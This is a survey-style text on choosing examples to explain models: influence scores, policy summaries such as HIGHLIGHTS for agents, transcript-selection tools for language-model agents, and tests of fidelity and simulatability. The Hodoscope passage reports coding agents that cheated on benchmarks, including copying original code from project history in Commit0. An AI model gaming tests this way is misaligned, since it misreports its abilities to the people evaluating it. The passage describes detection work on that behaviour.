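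The task was much easier than the reviewer's. The boundary was a straight line in two dimensions, which a few well-spread points on either side are enough to locate. Ten applications with 24 features each would leave far more room for error, especially if the classifier has sudden jumps like the one at the 40% debt limit. Bhatt and colleagues also didn't compare against a set chosen for diversity alone, and they left out prototypes because they wanted examples that depend on the model. The result therefore shows that adding diversity to influence helps, but it doesn't show that influence contributed anything.

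### Scoring a set by its gradients

Schoenegger and Roth propose a way to score a set of training examples without people or retraining. Their selection relevance score measures how well the examples' gradients can reproduce the gradient of the output in question. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the output and for each chosen example.
2. Give each example a weight, so that the weighted sum of the examples' gradients comes close to the output's gradient. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one.
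3. Divide the squared length of the output's gradient by the squared length of the remaining error, averaging each over all the outputs tested.

The score, in decibels (dB), is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared gradient divided by the squared error. At +10 dB the squared error is a tenth of the squared gradient, and at −10 dB it is ten times as large. At 0 dB the error is as large as the gradient. Guessing a gradient of zero also scores 0 dB, so a set of examples with that score is no better than showing none.

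Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a collection of instructions and answers. They explained 1,000 outputs using about 86,600 of the training examples, which they ranked with three methods. DataInf approximates the influence formula, LESS compares gradients, and token overlap counts shared words and pieces of words without using the model.

To reduce repetition, they took the top 100 examples in a ranking and selected from them with facility location. A setting called λ controls the balance between influence and coverage. At λ = 0, the method simply takes the top of the ranking, and at λ = 1 it considers only coverage of those 100 examples. The table shows the scores for sets of ten:

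| How the ten examples were chosen | DataInf ranking | Token-overlap ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.9 dB | +22.2 dB |
| AIDE | −20.7 dB | +22.1 dB |
| DIVINE | −17.3 dB | +23.8 dB |
| Facility location, λ = 0.5 | −20.3 dB | **+30.0 dB** |
| Facility location, coverage only | −19.5 dB | +15.5 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Bottom of the ranking | **−0.1 dB** | −1.0 dB |

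LESS gave much the same results as DataInf. Adding coverage improved the influential sets by about 3 dB, but they still scored far below random sets. When examples were chosen by token overlap, balancing overlap with coverage worked best. At +30 dB, the length of the error is only about 3% of the gradient's, so the training data may have contained near-copies of some test prompts.

#### Why the least influential examples score best

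The least influential examples do better on this score than random or highly influential ones. Schoenegger and Roth defend this result by arguing that removing such examples is least likely to change the output. The rule about weights suggests a simpler explanation. If the weights must sum to one, the reconstruction is an average of the examples' gradients, and the method can't shrink a gradient that is too long.

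Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 0), and compare two sets of one example each. The first example has the gradient (10, 0), which points in the same direction as the output's. A weight of 0.1 would reproduce the output's gradient, but the rule fixes the weight at 1, so the squared error is 81 and the score is −19.1 dB. The second example has the gradient (0, 0.1), which is unrelated to the output, but its squared error is only 1.01, so it gets a much higher score of −0.04 dB.

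In the table, a score of −22.9 dB means the error is about 14 times as long as the output's gradient, which is possible only if the influential examples have very long gradients. This fits the earlier point about outliers and mislabelled cases, but it doesn't show that the examples are irrelevant. The least influential examples probably score close to 0 dB because their gradients add almost nothing.

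Schoenegger and Roth tried other rules for the weights in preliminary experiments, including some without the sum-to-one requirement, and saw no substantial change in the rankings. Long gradients may therefore not be the whole explanation. But the large negative scores do depend on the rule, because if all the weights could be zero, the best weights would never give a score below 0 dB.

They also checked the score by training each model for one more step on the chosen examples and measuring whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random examples did. Across all sets, the correlation between this measure and the score was only 0.09. Among sets that scored above 0 dB it was 0.58, but this came from sets chosen by token overlap, for which the correlation was about 0.5 in each model. For sets chosen by DataInf and LESS, it was negative in every model. The score is therefore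 better supported as a test of similar examples than of influential ones, and Schoenegger and Roth warn against using it alone to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Similar examples and influential ones

Given the success of token overlap, one could skip estimating influence and show people the training examples most similar to an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does roughly this for a language model called Steerling, because inverting the Hessian is impractical at its scale. The system searches for training passages whose internal representations resemble that of the output, and the paper states that this does not estimate the effect of removing a passage.

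Readers can easily mistake a training example that resembles the model's output for one that influenced it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares ways of tracing generated images back to training images. Some of the methods rank images by visual similarity alone, without using the model that generated the picture, yet their top results look as plausible as those of the other methods. The paper concludes that agreement at the top of the rankings is not enough to show that a method has found the real causes. A better test is to remove the chosen examples, retrain the model and see whether the output changes.

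Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would become about an output without them. This favors examples that reduce uncertainty about a prediction over those with noisy labels. It also discourages repetition, since a second copy of an example reduces uncertainty little further. Their experiments cover changes in predictions after removal, retrieval of known sources, and selection of small training sets.

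There is little evidence that people learn more from influential examples than from random ones. Schoenegger and Roth's 2026 comparison with random examples did not involve people. In Bhatt and colleagues' study, points chosen by influence alone beat random points by 0.59 to 0.48 with five points and 0.39 to 0.33 with ten. With ten people per comparison and standard deviations of 0.7 or more, these gaps could easily be due to chance. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of methods for finding influential examples is explanation, and that the most influential past examples need not be the best ones to train on next.

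### From one output to the whole model

RelatIF, AIDE and the selection relevance score all explain single outputs. The problems they address, outliers and repetition, also arise in whole-model summaries, because large gradients and near-duplicates affect any influence ranking. Their measured results don't transfer, however, and some of their remedies don't either. If the target is total training loss, an example's influence largely reflects its overall effect on the model, so dividing by that effect, as RelatIF does, would leave almost no differences between examples to rank.

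The bank therefore has to choose a target, such as the classifier's loss on held-out applications or the difference in its accuracy between two groups. Held-out applications are better than training data for this because, when training has minimised the average loss, the gradients of the training cases sum to zero and the influence formula gives zero for every example. The gradients for the six values, for example, are 9, 8, 7, −1, −2 and −21.

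The bank should also look beyond ten examples, because removing ten of 5,000 training applications will rarely change a classifier much, but removing a larger group can. Bhatt and colleagues studied a classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. When they removed the 10% of training records that ranked highest for making the classifier unfair, its unfairness on the training data fell by almost 70% and its accuracy by about 2%.

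The ten examples could represent such a group. The bank could proceed as follows:

1. Rank the training applications by their influence on the chosen target and keep the top 5%, which is 250 applications.
2. Retrain the classifier without them, and compare the change with the effect of removing 250 random applications.
3. If the influential group matters clearly more, choose ten examples from it with facility location, and print beside each one how many of the 250 it represents.

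This resembles Schoenegger and Roth's selection from the top 100, but adds a check that the group affects the model. If removing random applications changes the classifier just as much, the bank has no reason to tell the reviewer that these examples shaped it, and prototypes would be a better use of her time.

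## Choosing situations that show how an agent acts

The bank's classifier makes one decision per application, so each example so far has been a single case with a single output. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A self-driving car is an agent, and so is a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, or state. To explain a policy by example, we choose some states and show what the agent does in them.

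Choosing situations that show how an agent acts is harder than choosing loan applications. A single frame of a car turning its wheels explains little, so each example has to include what came before and after. At ten frames a second, an hour's drive contains 36,000 states, most of them almost identical to the one before. Most are also uneventful, so a few randomly chosen moments would probably miss the difficult decisions.

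### Moments when the choice of action matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the moments when the agent has most to lose from a wrong action. Their method uses the agent's action values. The value Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent predicts if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action:

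I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Missing a turn in a city matters little if the next one leads to a similar arrival time. But missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the state just before the exit has high importance.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a running buffer of the most important states:

1. Calculate the importance of the current state.
2. If the buffer has room, add the state. If the buffer is full and the state is more important than the least important one in it, replace that one.
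3. Save a clip of the states around each state added.
4. Wait a set number of states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each: 29 before the important state, the important state itself and ten after it. The wait was 50 states. Because of the wait, the algorithm ignores a serious danger that arises shortly after a milder one. The serious danger appears in the summary only if it falls within the milder one's clip or a similar danger comes up later.

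Important states often resemble one another, so the buffer can fill up with near-duplicates. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes step 2. It finds the state in the buffer most similar to the new one and replaces that state if the new one is more important. The new state can't replace any other state in the buffer, even a less important one.

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man meets these five states, far enough apart for the wait not to matter, and the buffer holds two:

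| State | Squares to nearest ghost | Squares to nearest power pellet | Value of left | Value of right | Value of up | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ghost close by | 2 | 12 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B: empty corridor | 10 | 11 | 60 | 62 | 61 | 2 |
| C: ghost closer still | 1 | 12 | 5 | 90 | 65 | **85** |
| D: power pellet in reach | 9 | 1 | 50 | 110 | 55 | 60 |
| E: fork in the maze | 8 | 7 | 40 | 55 | 45 | 15 |

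Both versions start by storing A and B. HIGHLIGHTS then replaces B with C and rejects D and E, so the viewer sees two escapes from a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with A, the stored state more similar to it, and replaces A with C. It then compares D with B and replaces B with D, so the viewer sees one escape and one power pellet.

This result depends on the order of the states. If C came directly after A, both would enter the buffer while it still had room. D would then be compared with A and rejected because 60 is less than 80, leaving the near-duplicates in place. Saving all the candidates and then choosing among them with one of the criteria described earlier would avoid this.

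Amir and Amir note that the importance score is sensitive to the number of possible actions, because it depends on the worst action even if the agent would never consider it. If the game had a "quit" button worth 0 points, the importance of the empty corridor would jump from 2 to 62. Using the gap between the best and second-best actions would prevent this. It would also put D first, with 55 points against 25 for C, because the agent has a second way to escape at C.

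A more serious problem for a reviewer looking for faults is that the values come from the agent. If a badly trained agent predicts the same reward for every action next to a ghost, that state has an importance of zero and the summary leaves it out. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

### The Pac-Man studies

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each person made nine choices, comparing all three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of summary.

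The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly chosen clips and with the first clips of the agent's play. The second, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. The results are odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the last column shows how often people would choose correctly with the stronger summary if they did so 60% of the time with the weaker one.

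| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio | 60% correct would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS over first clips | 1 | 12.09 | 95% |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 1 | 2.38 | 78% |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 2 | 3.06 | 82% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips | 2 | 5.15 | 89% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 2 | 4.2 | 86% |

Diversity made a significant difference only when participants compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants did worse on that pair with HIGHLIGHTS in the second experiment than in the first, which may have exaggerated the new version's advantage. However, the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data from both experiments.

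People's confidence didn't reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped them choose between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but they were no more confident than with random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

### Important moments and usual behaviour

People can pick the better of two agents without knowing how either one usually behaves. When participants explained their choices on the hardest pair, they often mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one of the clips. That led them to the right answer, but they couldn't tell from one clip how often the agent gets caught. If a car brakes too late on one trip in 50 and a five-clip summary includes that moment, the viewer sees a failure in 20% of the clips, ten times the true rate per trip.

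A summary of critical moments can also make an agent look better than it is. A wrong move at B loses only two points, so HIGHLIGHTS would rarely show an agent wasting moves in an empty corridor. But 500 such moves would lose 1,000 points, more than ten of the worst possible moves at C would lose.

Showing ordinary play instead can also mislead people. The first clips in the Pac-Man study were an unedited sample of each agent's play, and they were particularly misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to compare. Amir and Amir think this happened because the best agent took more risks early in the game, which some participants saw as bad play.

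One recommendation is that a summary reflect how likely each state is and show the viewer that likelihood. A designer could print a frequency under each clip ("happens about once in 50 trips") and reserve some clips for common situations. A designer could also mix several kinds of moment. One of the summaries in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes one clip for each of six kinds.

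### Choosing states from which a learner could rebuild the policy

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, start from what the viewer will do with the examples. They assume a particular kind of learner, M, and look for the set T of k states and actions from which that learner best reconstructs the agent's policy:

max ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k

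Here π* is the agent's true policy, π̂ is the learner's guess after seeing T, and ρ measures how similar the two are. A state is worth including if it improves the learner's predictions in other states, whether or not it is important.

Examples can be chosen for two kinds of learner. An imitator predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. For this learner, the algorithm greedily adds the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions on the remaining states. A goal-inferring learner works out which rewards would make the observed actions sensible and then plans as the agent would. For this learner, the algorithm chooses clips that rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible.

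A goal-inferring learner and an imitator can need different examples. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of nine squares to food on square 7, and the summary is one clip in which it walks from square 1 to the food and stops. The goal-inferring learner infers that the agent's goal is the food and predicts that it would walk left from square 9. The imitator has only seen the agent walk right, so it predicts the wrong move from squares 8 and 9. It needs a second clip that starts to the right of the food.

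Lage and colleagues simulated both learners in a coloured grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment. The learners usually reconstructed the agent's behaviour best from summaries made for them, and in the few exceptions the mismatched summary worked about as well. In the grid world example later shown to people, the goal-inferring learner correctly predicted the agent's action in 91% of unseen states from its own summary, and in 20% from the summary made for the imitator. These figures are not averages, because they come from a single example chosen to match the overall pattern.

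They then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict the agent's action in nine new states. Each person saw one domain and one kind of summary.

| Domain | Summary for an imitator | Summary for a goal-inferring learner | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | **45%** | 33% | 25% |
| Grid world | 38% | 37% | 20% |

With the unfamiliar medical data, 78% of participants described reasoning like the imitator, for example by looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring a goal. They did significantly better with the matching summary. But that summary showed separate states while the other showed short sequences, so the layout may account for some of the difference.

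In the grid world, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the remaining descriptions were too vague to classify. The kind of summary made no difference, even among those who inferred a goal. People who inferred a goal predicted correctly 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who imitated. How people reasoned therefore mattered more in this domain than which states they saw, though those who inferred a goal may also have been more careful.

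Neither model accounted for everything people did. Some people thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it used only the colours of the tiles. Designers using this approach should first ask a few viewers how they make their predictions. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) goes further and chooses demonstrations using a Bayesian model of the user's beliefs.

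### Adding reasons and written summaries

Clips show what the agent did but not why. Pac-Man may head for a power pellet because of the points for the pellet itself or for the ghosts it can eat afterwards. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore combines HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, which splits the value of an action by source. At D, the 110 points for moving right might consist of 50 for the pellet and 60 for ghosts. Each clip could also come with a saliency map, another local explanation, which marks the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. Both methods could help a viewer interpret a moment, but they don't correct a misleading choice of moments.

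A written summary can draw on far more behaviour than anyone could watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes for each of seven agents in simple grid games and turned every observation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote ten summaries of the patterns in each agent's behaviour. An embedding model measured how close each summary was to the average of the ten, and the researchers kept the fifth closest, because the closest tended to be too general and the furthest too specific.

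In a user study, participants preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and were at least as good at identifying agents from them. Admoni and colleagues also found substantial agreement between the texts and summaries by six experts. A text can state how often something happens, which five clips cannot. For example, one summary said an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps, and the true average was 20.25. But a language model can describe a pattern that isn't there, so a reviewer should be able to check each claim against clips. The agents in the study were also much simpler than a self-driving car or a language model that writes software.

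### Transcripts of language-model agents

Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with a language-model agent that writes to applicants, requests documents and looks up records. Each application now produces a transcript of messages, actions and results, and the reviewer can read only a few transcripts. HIGHLIGHTS is hard to apply here because such an agent usually has no action values. The agent can also write anything, so there is no fixed list of actions to search for the worst one.

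Several recent methods group the transcripts or their parts by meaning instead. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) turns each step of each transcript into an embedding and groups the steps with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A language model then names each cluster from a small sample of its steps. Because the language model reads only these samples, the method takes little enough compute to run on millions of steps. Dar writes that the clusters tend to be useful for understanding agents, but the main text includes no test with readers.

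Clustering can hide the cases that matter most. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives an example of an agent that decides whether to grant people access. Its answers formed two large clusters, with 58 and 37 answers, and three clusters of one answer each, which the analysis treated as negligible. But a single unusual answer may be the one that lets in the wrong person, just as the bank's only application with no income exposed a fault in its classifier.

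#### Actions that set one group apart

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for behaviour that is much more common in one group of transcripts than in others, such as those of a new model compared with older ones. Their tool works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, leaving out names and other details of the task.
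2. An embedding model turns the summaries into points, and the tool arranges them on a two-dimensional map.
3. The tool estimates how densely each group fills each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. It lists actions for review, each time choosing the one with the highest product of a weight, based on that difference, and the distance to the nearest action already listed.

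Choosing actions far from those already listed avoids repetition, but it could fill the list with unusual actions. The weight limits this, because an action with a weight of 0.1 must be more than ten times as far from the listed actions as one with a weight of 1 to be chosen first.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions by coding agents, in three collections where some agents had cheated. They measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of cheating:

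| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | **1** | **4** | **3** |
| Without comparing groups | **1** | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Choosing only for distance was worse on average than choosing at random in all three, which is more evidence against relying on diversity alone. The method also exposed a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite missing code. Some agents had copied the original code from the project's history. After the organisers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

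A program labelled cheating by matching fixed patterns, so the table measures the order of the list, not what readers noticed. The method also needs a comparison group, and it is weaker when the fault is equally common in every group or occurs only once or twice. A list of distinctive actions also misrepresents usual behaviour, much as HIGHLIGHTS can. In the SWE-bench collection, the suspicious searches of project history made up only 2% of the agent's actions.

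#### Transcripts that developers find informative

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) select whole transcripts without running a language model. They look for simple signs of trouble or success, such as a user rephrasing a request, an agent repeating the same call, a failed action or a user saying thanks. They drew 100 transcripts with this method, 100 at random and 100 with at least ten user messages, all from a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests from simulated customers.

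Three annotators judged whether each transcript gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, without knowing how the transcript had been chosen. By majority vote, 82% of the transcripts chosen by signals did, compared with 74% of the long ones and 54% of the random ones. The advantage over random selection was statistically significant, but the overall advantage over picking long transcripts was not. The annotators agreed only moderately.

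The measure counts each transcript separately, so ten that reveal the same fault count as ten successes. The selection also raises the apparent failure rate. The agent failed in 52 of the 100 transcripts chosen by signals but in 37 of the random ones. This is fine for a developer looking for things to fix, but a reviewer who took the 52 failures as typical would overestimate how often the agent fails.

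#### What reviewers learn from the transcripts

No test of these methods appears to have measured whether reviewers understand an agent better after reading the chosen transcripts. Zhong and colleagues measured how soon a fault appears, and Chen and colleagues measured how useful each transcript looks to a developer. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) aims for a representative set of benchmark tasks, but to make automatic testing cheaper rather than to give people examples to read. *AgentGUI* (2026) comes closer to measuring understanding, because it timed and scored eight people as they answered questions about what an agent had done. However, it compared two ways of displaying single runs rather than ways of choosing which runs to show.

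Until such evidence exists, the bank could group its agent's transcripts and present them to the reviewer in the same way as the applications, labelling distinctive and failed ones as exceptions. The bank could then show her the first half of some transcripts she hasn't seen and ask her what the agent will do next, much as Lage and colleagues did with their simulated patients.

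## Testing whether the chosen set explains the model

Before the bank gives ten applications to the reviewer, it should check that she can learn something about the classifier from them. Some tests need only a computer and some new applications, while the most expensive one needs people. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez meant their automatic measures to reduce the number of explanations people have to try, not to replace user studies. The bank can likewise run the automatic tests first and drop any set that fails them.

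Every test should compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size. If ten random applications do as well as the chosen ten, the selection method was no better than chance. A single random set may score well by luck, so the bank should draw a hundred or more if a computer does the scoring, and give each person a different random set if people do the scoring.

### Coverage and fidelity on new applications

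The first test is run on applications that were not used to choose the examples. Coverage here is the share of these applications within a fixed distance of a chosen example. Fidelity is the share for which the classifier's output matches that of the nearest chosen example.

Suppose that, in the earlier pool of 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30, the classifier refuses the applications at 10 and 11 and approves the other four. The bank has chosen 1 and 10 as examples. Six new applications arrive, and the bank counts each one as covered if it is within 3 of an example.

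| New application | Nearest example | Covered? | Example's decision | Classifier's decision | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | **No** |
| 9 | 10 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| 12 | 10 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| 28 | 10 | **No** | Refuse | Approve | **No** |

The chosen pair has 83% coverage and 67% fidelity. Random selection would give averages of 62% and 59% over all 15 possible pairs, so the selection improves coverage much more than fidelity.

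The two mismatches need different remedies. The application at 28 is far from both examples, so a third example near it would help. The application at 4 is close to an approved example but on the other side of the classifier's boundary, so the reviewer needs to see where the decisions change.

The bank needs both measures because fidelity can hide large gaps in coverage. The pair {10, 30} also has a fidelity of 67%, but it covers only half of the new applications. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, found a more extreme case in models that classify heartbeat recordings by their closest prototype. Three models had a fidelity of 1.00, but none of their four prototypes lay near the centre of any cluster, so their cluster coverage was 0.00. Such models have high fidelity partly by design. A loan classifier could show the same pattern if the examples were a millionaire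 and a bankrupt applicant. Most applicants might be closer to the example that shares their outcome but resemble neither.

Averaging the measures can hide the problem again. Monke and colleagues weight nine scores equally, so a zero for coverage lowers the average by at most 0.11. The three models averaged 0.56 to 0.59, not far below the 0.65 to 0.68 for models trained with another method.

Fidelity is also misleading when one decision is much more common than the other. If the classifier approves 90% of applicants, a set of ten approvals would score 90%. The bank should therefore calculate fidelity separately for approvals and refusals and average the two figures, which gives this set 50%.

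### Why the selection score is not enough

Facility location on the applicants' raw data scores how well the chosen examples represent the applicants. If the bank replaced its classifier with a coin toss, the method would choose the same ten applications and give them the same score, although no examples could teach anyone to predict a coin toss. Only a test that uses the classifier's outputs on new applications can show whether the examples also represent its decisions.

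High fidelity does not guarantee that people can use the examples, because a computer finds the nearest example when fidelity is calculated. Poché and colleagues note in their survey that people may not see why a model treats two cases as similar. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model uses the shape. The reviewer may match a new applicant to an example by income when the bank's measure matched them by debt. The bank can partly check for this by recalculating fidelity with a simpler measure, such as distance on the three features it displays most prominently. If fidelity falls to the level of random sets, the examples probably work only for someone who can calculate the original measure.

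### Stability across resampled pools

The second test shows whether the set depends on which applications happened to be in the pool. The bank splits its 5,000 applications into two random halves, selects ten examples from each and compares the two sets. It repeats this with, say, 50 different splits. Separate halves make a stricter test than overlapping samples, whose shared applications tend to make the two sets similar.

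Counting the cases that two sets share is a poor way to judge whether a reviewer would learn much the same thing from each. In the small pool, {1, 10} and {2, 11} have no application in common, but their nearest examples give the same decision for all six new applications. The sets {1, 10} and {1, 30} share an application, but their nearest examples agree on only three of the six, because {1, 30} contains no refusal.

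A better comparison is how often the two sets predict the same decision on new applications. The bank should also compare the kinds of applicant and reasons for refusal in each set, since two sets can predict the same decisions but show different reasons for them.

Monke and colleagues measure a different kind of stability. They train several models under the same conditions and score how similar their prototypes are, from 0 to 1. On the heartbeat data, the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. Low scores could reflect unstable prototypes or real differences between the models, like those among the 100 copies of BERT. The bank should therefore keep the classifier fixed while it tests the selection. It can also retrain the classifier separately to check whether the examples change when the decisions do.

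A method can be stable and still leave out self-employed applicants every time, so stability does not show that a set is complete. Random sets vary more, but some of them will include that group.

### A planted fault

To find out whether a set would reveal a problem, the bank can create one. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that tabular data lack benchmarks in which researchers know the correct concepts in advance, and they propose building artificial ones. A planted fault gives the bank one known fact about its own classifier:

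1. Train a copy of the classifier on data altered to teach it a fault, such as approving anyone who asks for a loan to buy a boat.
2. Confirm that the copy learned the fault by changing only the loan's purpose on some applications and checking whether the decisions change.
3. Run the whole selection again on the altered classifier.
4. Check whether any chosen example shows the fault.
5. Give the set to people who don't know about the fault and ask them what looks wrong.

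The second step matters because a model can do well on artificial data without using the intended feature. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes this weakness in tests that compare explanations with a known answer.

The fourth and fifth steps can give different results, because people may overlook a clue in the examples, as many did with the wolves and huskies. The bank should also show a second group of people a set from the unaltered classifier. If that group reports just as many faults, the first group may have been guessing.

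Overriding the classifier's outputs with a simple rule would take less computation than retraining, but it would leave the hidden layers unchanged, so a selection method that uses those layers might miss a fault it would find in a real model. A method that uses only the applicants' data will not show the fault unless one of its ten cases happens to be a boat loan.

The bank should repeat the test with faults of different sizes and kinds. If a fault affects 5% of applications, a random set of ten will include at least one affected case 40% of the time. A selection method that finds one less often is worse than chance for that kind of fault. Finding one planted fault doesn't show that a method would find others, especially if the people who planned the test also designed the selection method.

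### People predicting the classifier's decisions

The most direct test measures simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's outputs on new cases. In the *ConSim* (2025) version of this test, participants first learn about the task, then see cases with the model's outputs, and finally predict its outputs on other cases.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) showed how to separate the effect of an explanation from everything else that helps people predict a model's behavior. The study tested five explanation methods on two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

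In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do after a change to the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

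The test cases contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so someone who always gave the true answer would be right only half the time. Participants also had to answer every question, which prevented a method from looking good by covering only easy cases. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
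|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchor (a rule that usually guarantees the same prediction) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
| Decision boundary (steps that would change the prediction) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| Prototype | −2.6 (±9.6) | **+9.5** (±8.6) |
| All four combined | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Prototypes helped significantly in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test, which is closer to the reviewer's task. The only other significant result was LIME's gain of 11.3 points across both tests on the income data. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, counting those by type of data, so about one would pass the usual threshold by chance if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are also wide, so a null result doesn't rule out a useful gain.

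For each prediction, the prototype method showed the most similar prototype and the features that made it similar, rather than a set of examples chosen to explain the model overall. Participants had to match cases by a similarity they could not always see. For one review, the method highlighted no important words in the prototype, which left people without a clear reason for the match.

The first round of the forward test is more relevant to the bank, because participants had seen only 16 cases with the model's outputs. They predicted 69.7% of outputs correctly. This suggests that people can learn something from ordinary examples, but no group made predictions without examples, so part of the score may come from good guesses about what causes a model to make mistakes. Some participants also found it hard to remember the examples, which they could not look at while predicting, so the reviewer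 should keep hers in view.

#### Later studies

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, compared two ways of choosing three examples to accompany each prediction. They recruited 98 people to judge a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. One group saw the nearest training examples from the predicted class, while the other saw examples from that class that shared its typical features, even if they looked less like the image being classified.

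Participants judged whether each of 36 predictions was correct; half were wrong. They judged 70% correctly with the more typical examples, taking 12.9 seconds per item, and 65% with the nearest ones, taking 15.7 seconds. Typical examples apparently made it easier to see that a misclassified image did not belong. The gain is modest, and the study did not test random examples or no examples. Judging whether a prediction is correct is also a different task from predicting what the classifier would do.

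Baer and colleagues tested whether more accurate explanations lead to better predictions. They showed 200 people artificial time series with a highlighted region that was supposed to explain a simulated AI's decision. The highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each person saw only one level. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 decisions without feedback.

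Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. The study did not use examples as explanations, but its results are a reason not to assume that a few points of fidelity will make a difference to the reviewer. Some participants also predicted accurately while describing the wrong pattern, so the bank should ask people to explain the classifier's decisions as well as predict them.

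Few studies have tested example-based explanations in this way. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that prototypes helped people anticipate a driving agent's failures without raising their overall confidence. The studies of DIVINE and of the stock-price forecasts also measured what people learned from sets of examples, but both used very simple models.

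#### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because studies with people are expensive, some researchers use a program or a language model to make the predictions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to make the predictions in Hase and Bansal's forward test. With 16 training cases, the program reached 94.2% accuracy with LIME and 89.2% with Anchor. People also scored higher with LIME (81.9%) than with Anchor (75.8%), but their scores had margins of error of almost nine points, so the agreement is weak evidence. The program was also much more accurate than people, so its success shows that an explanation contains useful information but doesn't show that a person can use it.

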